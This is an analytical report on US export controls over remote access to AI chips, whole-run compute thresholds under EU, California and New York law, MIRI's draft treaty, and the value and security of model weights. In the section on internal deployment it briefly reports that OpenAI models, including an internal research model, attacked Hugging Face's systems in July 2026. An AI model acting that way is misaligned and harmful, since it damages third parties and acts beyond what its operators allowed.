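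The control stopped a Shanghai company from buying chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, but it was much less clear whether the subsidiary could rent them. If a Malaysian data centre bought chips and rented them to the subsidiary, the chips could be considered "for" either the data centre or its customer. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the 2023 rule didn't expressly include computing delivered as a service, and companies generally assumed it was allowed.

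BIS discouraged some of this business in May 2025 without banning it. A policy statement, summarised in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, made it a "red flag" to supply chips to a provider that trained AI models for covered companies. A red flag is a warning that the customer might be working on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign firm that trained a model capable of supporting such work risked being added to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. Chinese companies could still rent computing power to train ordinary commercial models.

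In January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register set conditions for licensing certain chip sales to China, including that the recipient screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. BIS could thus already restrict remote use as a condition of a licence, but a data centre in Malaysia didn't yet need a licence. The end of the Biden administration's diffusion rule had left it unclear whether the 2023 control still applied to subsidiaries of covered companies wherever they were. On 31 May, BIS issued guidance that it did, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports.

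### Section 744.24

BIS announced its remote access rule on 15 November 2026 as an interim final rule, a type that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. It also formally repealed the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights.

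The main provision, a new section 744.24 of the EAR, requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that the data centre provides, or will provide, covered companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The requirement applies to the export of chips, but it depends on who rents their computing power. BIS decides on applications case by case.

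BIS now uses "super intelligence" (SI) where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". The new term covers ordinary systems as well as unusually powerful ones. For example, BIS classes software that recommends products to shoppers as an "SI tool".

#### The chips and the threshold

Section 744.24 covers the advanced chips already on the US control list, servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It doesn't cover high-bandwidth memory sold as a separate component. For many other goods, exporters can ignore American parts that make up only a small share of a foreign product's value, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption doesn't apply here. A foreign-made server is therefore covered if it contains a covered chip.

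The threshold is 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is the US measure of a chip's speed:

TPP = 2 × R × b,

where R is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, and b is the length of the numbers in bits. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, which at 16 bits means 989.5 trillion operations per second. Meta achieved only about 400 trillion in training Llama 3.1 405B, so TPP measures what a chip could do at best.

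Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of a group of chips. By the National Law Review's calculation, 758 H100s exceed the threshold, as do 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or five racks of GB200s. The diffusion rule would have let a customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold.

A customer who stayed just below the threshold, with 757 H100s running at Meta's speed, would need more than a year to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and about four years to repeat the Llama run. The clusters in the press reports were larger. The 300 servers that a Chinese developer rented in Malaysia would total about 38 million TPP if each held eight H100s, and INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia would total about 83 million.

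A threshold based on total processing performance (TPP) limits how much computing power a customer can have at any one time, but not how long the customer can keep it. A covered company that rents 700 H100s for two years gets 21 times as much computation as one that rents 800 for a month, but only the second crosses the threshold.

#### Linked data centers

BIS also counts computing power across "linked data centers". Suppose that one site in Japan and another in South Korea each provide 400 H100s to the same Chinese company. Each site provides

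400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 TPP,

which is well below the threshold. Together they provide

2 × 6,332,800 = 12,665,600 TPP,

which exceeds it. If the sites are linked, anyone who knowingly sends them chips for this purpose needs a licence. If they aren't, neither site crosses the threshold. The customer could also stay below it by giving up 43 of the 800 chips.

Linked data centers are separate facilities that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", in the rule's words as quoted by WilmerHale. Morrison Foerster adds that they balance workloads and replicate data. They don't need a dedicated cable between them, because BIS includes "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure", as quoted in the National Law Review. If one cloud company owned two sites and ran them as a single pool, they would almost certainly qualify.

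The answer is less clear if the sites belong to unrelated companies and only the customer connects them. With a method such as DiLoCo, the customer could train one model on all 800 chips over an ordinary internet connection. The customer's program would share one workload between the sites, but the data centres would otherwise be no more connected than any two businesses on the internet. The definition could be read to include or exclude this arrangement. Even if it is included, the licence requirement depends on what the supplier or operator knows, and the two operators might not know about each other.

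A sequential run creates less of a problem for the threshold. A company that used 400 H100s in Japan and then sent its checkpoint to 400 in South Korea would never have more than 400 at once, so it would gain no computing power. Moving a run that was above the threshold to another foreign country wouldn't avoid the licence requirement either, because section 744.24 applies to foreign data centres worldwide.

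#### Customers and their customers

A company registered outside China can still be a covered company. The developer in the Malaysian case rented its servers through a company it had registered in Malaysia, which would now count as Chinese if its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. WilmerHale describes the threshold as applying to covered companies' total access, which suggests that two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each at one site would together exceed it.

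A Chinese company could try to avoid these provisions by hiring someone else to train its model. BIS addresses this in the rule's preamble, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The requirement extends to a data centre whose customer is not a covered company but is training models for one, "participating in the training" of such models, or providing models to one. A Singaporean start-up that trained a model on rented chips for a client in Beijing would fall under the rule, even if the client never used the chips.

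Read literally, the last of these categories is so broad that it could include a European developer that trains a model for the world market and happens to sell it to a Chinese bank. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also describes the rule as applying when a customer trains or supplies models that go to covered companies, and does not limit it to models made to order.

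#### A change of use without a shipment

Many of the chips that Chinese companies might rent are already outside the United States. BIS therefore treats a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as a "transfer (in-country)", which the EAR already covered. A German data centre that bought 2,000 H100s for European customers would need a licence to later rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai, even though the chips would not move.

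Morrison Foerster notes that this applies to whoever has the chips, including operators that took no part in exporting them. WilmerHale finds no exception for foreign data centres that American companies run. BIS is thus using a law about moving goods to regulate a service.

This approach leaves out data centres inside the United States. The National Law Review points out that the EAR defines an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country, and that a chip in an American data centre has not been exported. The text of section 744.24 would not cover a Chinese company that rented 1,000 H100s in Virginia. The company could pause a training run in Malaysia and resume it in Virginia from the checkpoint without needing a licence under this section. The US government can regulate providers on its own territory in other ways, but the executive order that required American cloud providers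 to verify foreign customers lost its force in January 2025.

#### Know-your-customer checks at second hand

A chip seller can break the rule only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability of that use. To show that it lacked such knowledge, a seller must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must establish whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS wants to stop companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", according to the preamble as quoted in the National Law Review.

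If a data centre can't or won't supply this information, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. A data centre with strict confidentiality agreements might therefore have trouble buying chips even if it has no Chinese customers. Sellers who ship without a licence must warn the buyer that a later change of use will require one, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS can also require a licence for particular shipments by sending a company a letter.

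The seller's task becomes harder with each additional company in the chain. A server maker can ask a data centre who its customers are. But to apply the provision on intermediaries, somebody also has to find out whom those customers are training models for, and the customers may be the only ones who know. For this reason, Holland & Knight and WilmerHale both expect the rule to require more extensive checks.

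#### The 90-day deadline and recommender systems

Data centres that already provided covered companies with "significant" computing power before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", in the words Morrison Foerster quotes. That threat is serious for an operator that wants to buy newer chips, but less so for one that already has all the chips it needs. WilmerHale objects that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition these licences would lift. A training run as long as Meta's, which took 67 days, could start on the day the rule took effect and finish before the deadline.

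If the exporter reports the arrangement, BIS exempts computing power that a data centre provides only for "commercial recommender systems", which online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show people. A system qualifies only if it is "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for such purposes and does not generate new content. Because a customer could use the same GPUs to train a language model, anyone relying on the exemption needs to know what the customer's programs do as well as who the customer is.

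### BIS's new reading of the 2023 control

BIS also claims that renting to covered companies could be illegal even before November 2026. In the preamble, it writes that the older control on chips "for an entity", section 744.23(a)(3), "has never been limited" to companies that take delivery. On this reading, chips are also "for" a covered company that buys them through others or remotely uses more than 50% of a data centre's computing power.

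The older control has a test based on the customer's share of a data centre, while section 744.24 depends on total computing power. The following examples, all using H100s, show how the results can differ.

| H100s in the data centre | H100s for covered companies | Share | Aggregate TPP | Licence under 2023 control, as BIS now reads it | Licence under section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 150 | 75% | 2.4 million | Yes | No |
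| 2,000 | 700 | 35% | 11.1 million | No | No |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 15.8 million | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 14.2 million | Yes | Yes |

A developer could therefore stay outside both controls by renting a small part of a large data centre, or of several data centres if BIS didn't consider them linked.

BIS advises companies that broke the older control to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and the National Law Review mocks them as the discovery of a rule that nobody had noticed. BIS can easily argue that chips are "for" a Chinese company that pays an intermediary to buy them. The argument is much weaker for a company that rents them, because BIS had written since 2009 that providing computing power wasn't subject to the EAR. Anyone who relied on that advice has a good reason to dispute a penalty. The new reading also fits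 poorly with the 90-day deadline, since a data centre used mainly by Chinese companies would have time to apply for a licence under one section while BIS considered it in breach of another.

### Licences for five more countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within these countries. This applies to any amount of computing power and any intended use. Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are excluded if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes BIS as citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". BIS can add more countries.

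Four of the five are the South-east Asian countries whose data centres had attracted Chinese developers. The licence requirement lets BIS examine who will use the chips before they are exported, without having to prove what the seller knew. It may favour American cloud companies over local ones, because a Malaysian operator needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can receive without one.

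Law firms' accounts of the rule differ on whether it adds a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight says it does, and is the only one of the four firms to describe an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. WilmerHale, Morrison Foerster and Jones Day name only the five other countries. They may differ because exporters already needed licences for most of the Middle East before the diffusion rule, and Morrison Foerster reports that BIS has restored those older requirements for three groups of countries, one of which includes the Emirates. Exporters would then need a licence on either account.

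### The government's reasons and the dispute over its authority

The Bureau of Industry and Security argues in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that cloud computing has made it increasingly possible to use American chips from countries that can't import them. It wants to stop companies from getting around its restrictions on chip shipments by renting computing power in another country. The reported cases support this argument. The engineers who flew to Malaysia brought home a trained model without taking any chips to China, so controlling shipments alone didn't stop their employer from getting the model.

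Congress may not have given BIS this power. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises BIS to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. WilmerHale argues that BIS now appears to regulate a service that foreign companies provide, and that the agency had supported a bill to expand its powers, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA.

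BIS has a stronger case for the rule's controls on new shipments than for its controls on chips already abroad. When it requires a licence for a new shipment because of how the recipient will use the chips, it is still regulating an export, and the EAR already contained other controls based on use. When a German operator rents out chips it has owned for years, nothing is exported and the chips don't change hands, so the rule depends on counting a new customer as a transfer. A court could accept the first kind of control and reject the second, which would leave BIS able to block new shipments but not to restrict the use of chips already abroad.

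The government may not have been united behind the rule either. BIS is part of the Commerce Department, but it announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had supported, would add remote access to the activities that the 2018 law lets BIS regulate, so that BIS could license it and impose penalties. Michael Lawler, a Republican from New York, sponsored the bill, and the House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic senators backed a Senate version, according to Crowell & Moring. After the vote, the House bill went to the Senate's banking committee, according to The Lobby News' *Remote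 Access Security Act*.

The bill defines remote access partly as a foreign person's use, through a network connection, of an item "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", according to the summary in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. That definition seems to include chips in American data centres, which section 744.24 leaves out. The bill would therefore do more than settle the dispute over authority, but BIS would still have to write rules to use the new power.

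The Act had not become law by 18 November 2026, when WilmerHale published its alert. Bills that haven't passed lapse when a new Congress begins, and the next one convenes on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that lawmakers were trying in late November to attach several export-control bills to the annual defence bill, but it doesn't name the Act. If the Act lapses, opponents of the rule can argue that Congress considered giving BIS authority over remote access and didn't.

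### From legal text to enforcement

Section 744.24 sets out what BIS forbids but is not evidence that BIS will enforce it. The diffusion rule remained in the regulations for 22 months, and BIS now writes that the rule "has never been enforced".

The agency's recent record on the Entity List is also mixed. On 23 November 2026 it added Megaspeed and six other companies, its first additions since October 2025, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. The government had held off listing more than 100 other companies it considered security risks, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with China.

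*US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that one of the six was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian business. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and says it will challenge the decision. These listings concern suspected chip diversion, so they don't test the new controls on remote use. An early test will come after 17 February 2027, when BIS has to decide whether to refuse new chips to data centres that still serve Chinese developers without a licence.

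## Laws and treaty drafts that count compute over a whole run

Section 744.24 depends on how much computing power a customer has at any one time. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that depend instead on the total computation used to train a model, however long that took. Moving a run to another country doesn't reset that total. A government can apply such a law without controlling the data centre, but it needs some other legal authority over the company, which usually comes from the company doing business on its territory.

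### A run split between two countries

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens in country A. It then sends the checkpoint to country B and continues there with another 30 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight for each token, the totals are:

Country A: 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Country B: 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

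Whole run: 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

On clusters like the one that trained Llama 3.1 405B, the two stages would take about 85 and 127 days.

California regulates models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The whole run exceeds that threshold but neither stage does, so the law covers the model only if it counts the stages together. The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is ten times lower, and the run would pass it after about 4.2 trillion tokens, long before leaving country A. Keeping every stage within the European threshold would require twelve stages.

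A low threshold also covers more models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to an update. The EU amended the AI Act in July, but the changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) don't include the threshold.

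### How the European Union counts

The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a model, which is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time, for money or for free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list examples such as a chatbot on a website, access through a cloud service, and an upload to a public repository. The provider's location doesn't matter, so a Chinese company that trained a model in Malaysia and let Europeans download it would come under the Act. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

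The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main pre-training run through any later training by the provider or on the provider's behalf. The compute used to train a checkpoint therefore still counts toward the model's total after the checkpoint moves to another country.

Providers can estimate the total from the numbers of weights and tokens, as above, or from the hardware:

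C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H a chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed achieved. If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results. The same procedure works for a run that changes countries. For example, 16,384 H100s running for 85 days at 40% of their peak speed would perform the 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of the first stage. The provider needs records from both data centres to use this method, whereas the estimate from weights and tokens needs none.

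The Commission wants providers to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes generating private synthetic training data, even examples that the provider later discards. It also includes training any existing weights that the provider starts from, averages or merges. The work of every site in a DiLoCo run would therefore count. Providers may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one.

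A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will pass the threshold. Because companies plan their compute in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate it before pre-training begins. In the example, a developer who planned to offer the model in Europe would have to give notice around when training began in country A, months before the checkpoint moved. The estimate may be wrong by up to 30%. A developer who honestly expected to use 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore end up slightly above the threshold, so the guidelines also require it to monitor its compute use during the run.

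The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some concerned safety and security at developers of advanced models, and others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published adequate summaries of their training data. If a provider's documents are insufficient, the Commission can also test the model itself. These tests can show what a model can do, but not exactly how much computation went into it or where.

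### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. The bill's definitions contain no condition about where the training takes place. If one developer ran both stages of the example, the model would be a frontier model.

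The law would apply to the developer before training reached 10²⁶ operations, because a "frontier developer" includes anyone who has started training a model and intends to use that much compute on it. Unlike the EU, California doesn't require notice of a planned run. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

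Sending a checkpoint to another company for further training doesn't count as releasing it, because the law excludes transfers whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer could therefore hand over an unfinished frontier model without publishing anything about it at that point.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed substantial amendments on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as close to California's, with a few important differences. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that one amendment replaced a compute test for "large" developers with a revenue test. The state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed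 rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, as quoted in Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The place of training can therefore matter under the New York law, but not under the European or Californian definitions. A model trained in New York could fall under the Act even if the developer offered it only elsewhere. If only one stage of a run took place in New York, someone would have to decide whether the developer had "developed" the model there.

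### When different companies run the stages

The laws are easiest to apply when one company plans the whole run. The table shows who would probably have duties under each law if the work on the example run were divided, assuming the finished model goes on sale in Europe and California.

| Who trains the model | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| One developer runs both stages | The developer | The developer |
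| A contractor runs one stage for the developer | The developer | The developer, which started the training |
| Two subsidiaries run one stage each | The company that supplies the model under its name | Probably the parent, if it planned the whole run |
| A second company takes over the checkpoint and works independently | The second company, and the first if it supplied its own version in the EU | Unclear |
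| A consortium trains the model | Usually its coordinator | Unclear |

Under the European guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In the example, the second company uses 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 150% of the original 4.8 × 10²⁵. Because the original model was already above the threshold, the Commission would presume that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The second company would then have to assess and reduce the risks of the model it supplies.

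If the second company can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the guidelines replace the one-third test with a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if that model was classed as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise. The second stage's compute is far above both thresholds.

The one-third test leaves a gap just below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, but the first company stayed below the threshold, and the second added only 22%, too little to become a provider under the test. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* describes an earlier draft that could make the second company responsible if it knew, or should have known, that the combined compute exceeded the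 threshold. The gap is fairly small, because a single modification below one third can bring the total to at most 1.33 × 10²⁵, and the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

#### A frontier model without a frontier developer

California's law is harder to apply when the second company is independent of the first. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the definition of a frontier model. The first company used 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations and the second used 7.2 × 10²⁵. If each company counts only its own work, neither is a frontier developer and nobody has to publish a report, even though the finished model is a frontier model.

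A court could instead add the first company's compute to the second's. The definition of a frontier model counts the original run along with changes that a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", and the legislature is unlikely to have written that phrase if it meant to let companies avoid the law by buying a half-trained model. But under this reading, a start-up that spent a few thousand dollars adapting a downloaded frontier model would also become a frontier developer, although the legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. In Europe, the one-third test spares such companies, but California has no equivalent.

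The first company's intentions also matter, even if the work each company does and where it does it stay the same. If the first company started the run planning to use 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations but ran out of money and sold the checkpoint midway, it was a frontier developer when training began. If it had always planned to stop at 4.8 × 10²⁵, it never was one.

California can revise the definitions. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend updates every year and consider whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered. New York's law may lead to the same dispute where it follows California's wording.

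A consortium with many contributors, like the one that trained Covenant-72B, raises a similar problem. The European Commission would usually hold the coordinator responsible, though it says the consortium itself could be the provider. In a fully decentralised run, there might be no organisation to fine.

### Reporting clusters under Executive Order 14110

Until its revocation in January 2025, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP if they trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report large computing clusters, which section 4.2 of the order provisionally defined by three conditions:

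- the machines stood in a single data centre;
- their network connections ran at more than 100 Gbit/s;
- together they could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

About 101,000 H100s would have met the last condition at 16-bit precision. Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 405B had about a sixth as many. Two data centres with 60,000 H100s each would have fallen outside the definition because they were separate sites, even if they worked on the same model and a very fast line connected them.

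Either of those data centres could have done the whole example run alone in about 58 days at the speed Meta achieved. The duty to report clusters would have missed the run whether or not it moved, and only the duty to report the run itself could have covered it. Still, a cluster report would have given the government something to check a developer's account against. If a company had reported a small training run while its largest cluster was busy for six months, the government could have asked it to explain the difference. California's law gives regulators no comparable list of hardware.

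### MIRI's draft treaty

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt risky development of superhuman AI, drafted an international agreement that would limit both training runs and clusters. A coalition of countries led by the United States and China would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning an existing model would be limited to 10²³ FLOP. Each stage of the example would exceed the legal limit on its own, by a factor of 48 in country A and 72 in country B.

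Owners would have to register every "covered chip cluster" for monitoring. The original definition, quoted in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), covers any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips count as one networked cluster if they meet any of these conditions:

- they are in the same place;
- the total bandwidth between the machines is more than 25 Gbit/s;
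- they are "networked to perform workloads together".

The last condition clearly covers distant sites that train one model over a slow connection, whoever owns them. The US rule on linked data centers is much less clear about whether it covers sites that only the customer connects. The draft's capacity limit is about 1/47 of the threshold in section 744.24.

Such a low limit makes a sequential run on unregistered clusters impractical. At the speed Meta achieved, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, and moving the checkpoint from one small cluster to the next wouldn't make the training faster. The second site would also be limited to adding 10²³ FLOP if inspectors treated resumed training as fine-tuning. To break the ban in a reasonable time, a developer would have to use many small clusters at once. The draft forbids this too, but an inspector who found one of the clusters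 might not be able to prove that it was working with others.

Rahman (2026) simulated this kind of evasion in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and found that developers could get around limits on single clusters, but that the cost rises steeply with the size of the run.

#### The memory limit and other countermeasures

MIRI responded by adding a second limit to the definition. A cluster would also have to be registered if its chips had more than 1,280 GB of fast memory in total, the amount on 16 H100s. Since each site usually holds a full copy of the model, less memory per site means a smaller model or more machines sharing one copy. Without the second limit, an owner could get more memory without registering by choosing chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed.

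According to MIRI, the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites. MIRI also claims that the change "closes the distributed training loophole", but the higher cost is a deterrent and wouldn't stop a government determined to pay it. The estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to scales nobody has tried, so the exact factors are uncertain.

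The draft therefore also relies on other measures. Governments would locate and track as many existing chips as possible when the agreement began, leaving few for secret use. Researchers who reported illegal training would receive rewards and legal protection. A network with tens of thousands of sites would need many technicians, any of whom might reveal it. The United States and China could inspect sites at random or on suspicion. Rahman adds that forensic accounting could uncover the purchases behind a hidden network.

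MIRI concludes that a developer would be very unlikely to keep such an operation secret. That is plausible if the first count of chips is nearly complete and the countries with large numbers of chips take part. A limit on total compute would not stop a country outside the agreement from hosting the run openly. MIRI's plan is much more ambitious than existing laws, which allow frontier training and require developers to report on it.

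### Models that stay out of the regulating country

The EU AI Act regulates models placed on the EU market, so it would usually not apply to a model supplied only elsewhere, even if part of the training took place in the EU. A company could, for example, train a model in France and supply it only in Asia. For the same reason, the Act protects Europeans from a foreign model only after somebody brings the model into the EU market.

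The company that has to account for a training run isn't always the one that developed the model. Suppose an Asian company gives its model to a software firm outside the EU, and the firm builds it into a product for European customers. The Commission would normally treat the Asian company as the model's provider. But if that company has clearly ruled out use in the EU, the software firm becomes the provider. It would have to account for a training run it had no part in, and the records might be in two other countries.

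Keeping a model inside the company is a less certain way of avoiding the Act. The guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights in the Union. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, examines four readings of the Act that would cover internal use, and objections based on its exemption for scientific research. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model is exempt. She raises the question because in July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model it used only internally.

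These arguments are strongest for a company that serves European customers but does not release its best model. They apply only weakly to a Chinese company that trains in Malaysia, takes the weights home and uses them only for Chinese customers, because the model would not enter the EU market and the people affected would be outside the EU.

California requires more from developers who don't release their models. Those above the revenue limit must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A San Francisco company that trained a frontier model abroad and kept it secret from the public would still have this duty. The law doesn't explicitly exempt foreign companies that do no business in California, but the state would have few practical ways to make them comply.

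Even a company within the law's reach can hide a run by not reporting it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can count them and need only the number of training tokens to estimate the compute. They have neither number for an undisclosed model. Employees might report the run, and SB 53 protects the confidentiality of such reports, but staff at one site may know only about their own stage. In the example, each stage uses less than 10²⁶ operations, so even someone who knew every detail of one stage could not tell from it that the whole run exceeded that number.

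## Model weights and the rules on moving them across borders

Laws that regulate models on the market have little effect on a developer that trains abroad, takes the weights home and keeps them there. A government that wants to control such a model can try to regulate the weights, since an offshore run is of little use until the developer receives them. The United States has tried this twice, with a general rule that it never enforced and a letter to one company, which it withdrew after 18 days.

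### What the weights are worth

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* estimated that training Llama 3.1 405B cost $170 million, about three times the $53 million calculated earlier for the same run. Stanford's figure is probably higher because it assumes a higher rent per chip. The finished weights take up 0.81 TB, so by Stanford's estimate each megabyte cost about $210. An ordinary hard drive can hold a copy, and a 10 Gbit/s line could send one in 11 minutes, whereas training took at least 67 days.

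According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the cost of frontier AI multiplies by two to three and a half each year. Model files are growing too, but they remain easy to move. At 16 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 5.6 TB, which a 10 Gbit/s line could transfer in about 75 minutes.

The weights also work without the chips used to train them. Llama 3.1 405B fits in the memory of sixteen H100s, about a thousandth of the number used to train it. Someone who obtains the weights can also train them further for a particular purpose at a tiny fraction of the original cost.

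The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the diffusion rule, says that developers often publish a model's architecture and supporting code, or competitors can work them out, but producing a new set of weights may be much harder.

A model's weights can be more dangerous than the product the public uses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. The classifiers are separate from the model, so anyone who stole the weights could run the model without them.

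However, the weights don't include the training data, the training software or the engineers' experience. A thief could use the model and adapt it, but would learn only part of what is needed to build its successor. Serving millions of users would also take far more than 16 chips.

### The value of a partly trained checkpoint

A checkpoint from the midpoint of the Llama run would save its new owner half of the computation, worth about $85 million at Stanford's estimate. It might also be nearly as good as the finished model, because training improves a model more and more slowly. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula for the loss:

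L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. For 405 billion weights, the formula gives a loss of 1.84 after 7.5 trillion tokens and 1.82 after 15 trillion, a difference of only 1%. The scaling formula that Charles and colleagues used, which has no lower limit on the loss, implies a difference of about 3% between models trained with the full computation and with half of it. Both figures extrapolate from much smaller models.

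These formulas describe completed runs. Developers make the weight updates smaller towards the end of training, which lowers the loss noticeably. A checkpoint taken midway would therefore perform worse than the formulas suggest until someone gave it a similar final phase. It would also lack the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems. A company with a modest cluster might be able to carry out both the final phase and the later training.

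A rule that covers weights only above a compute threshold can miss a checkpoint that is almost as useful as the finished model. A developer could send the checkpoint abroad just before training reaches the threshold, and the recipient would need relatively little computation to make it usable.

### Protecting weights from theft

A country can lose control of weights without anyone deciding to export them. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the RAND Corporation, identified 38 ways to attack a developer, from exploiting software flaws to bribing employees. They defined five security levels according to the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

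| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
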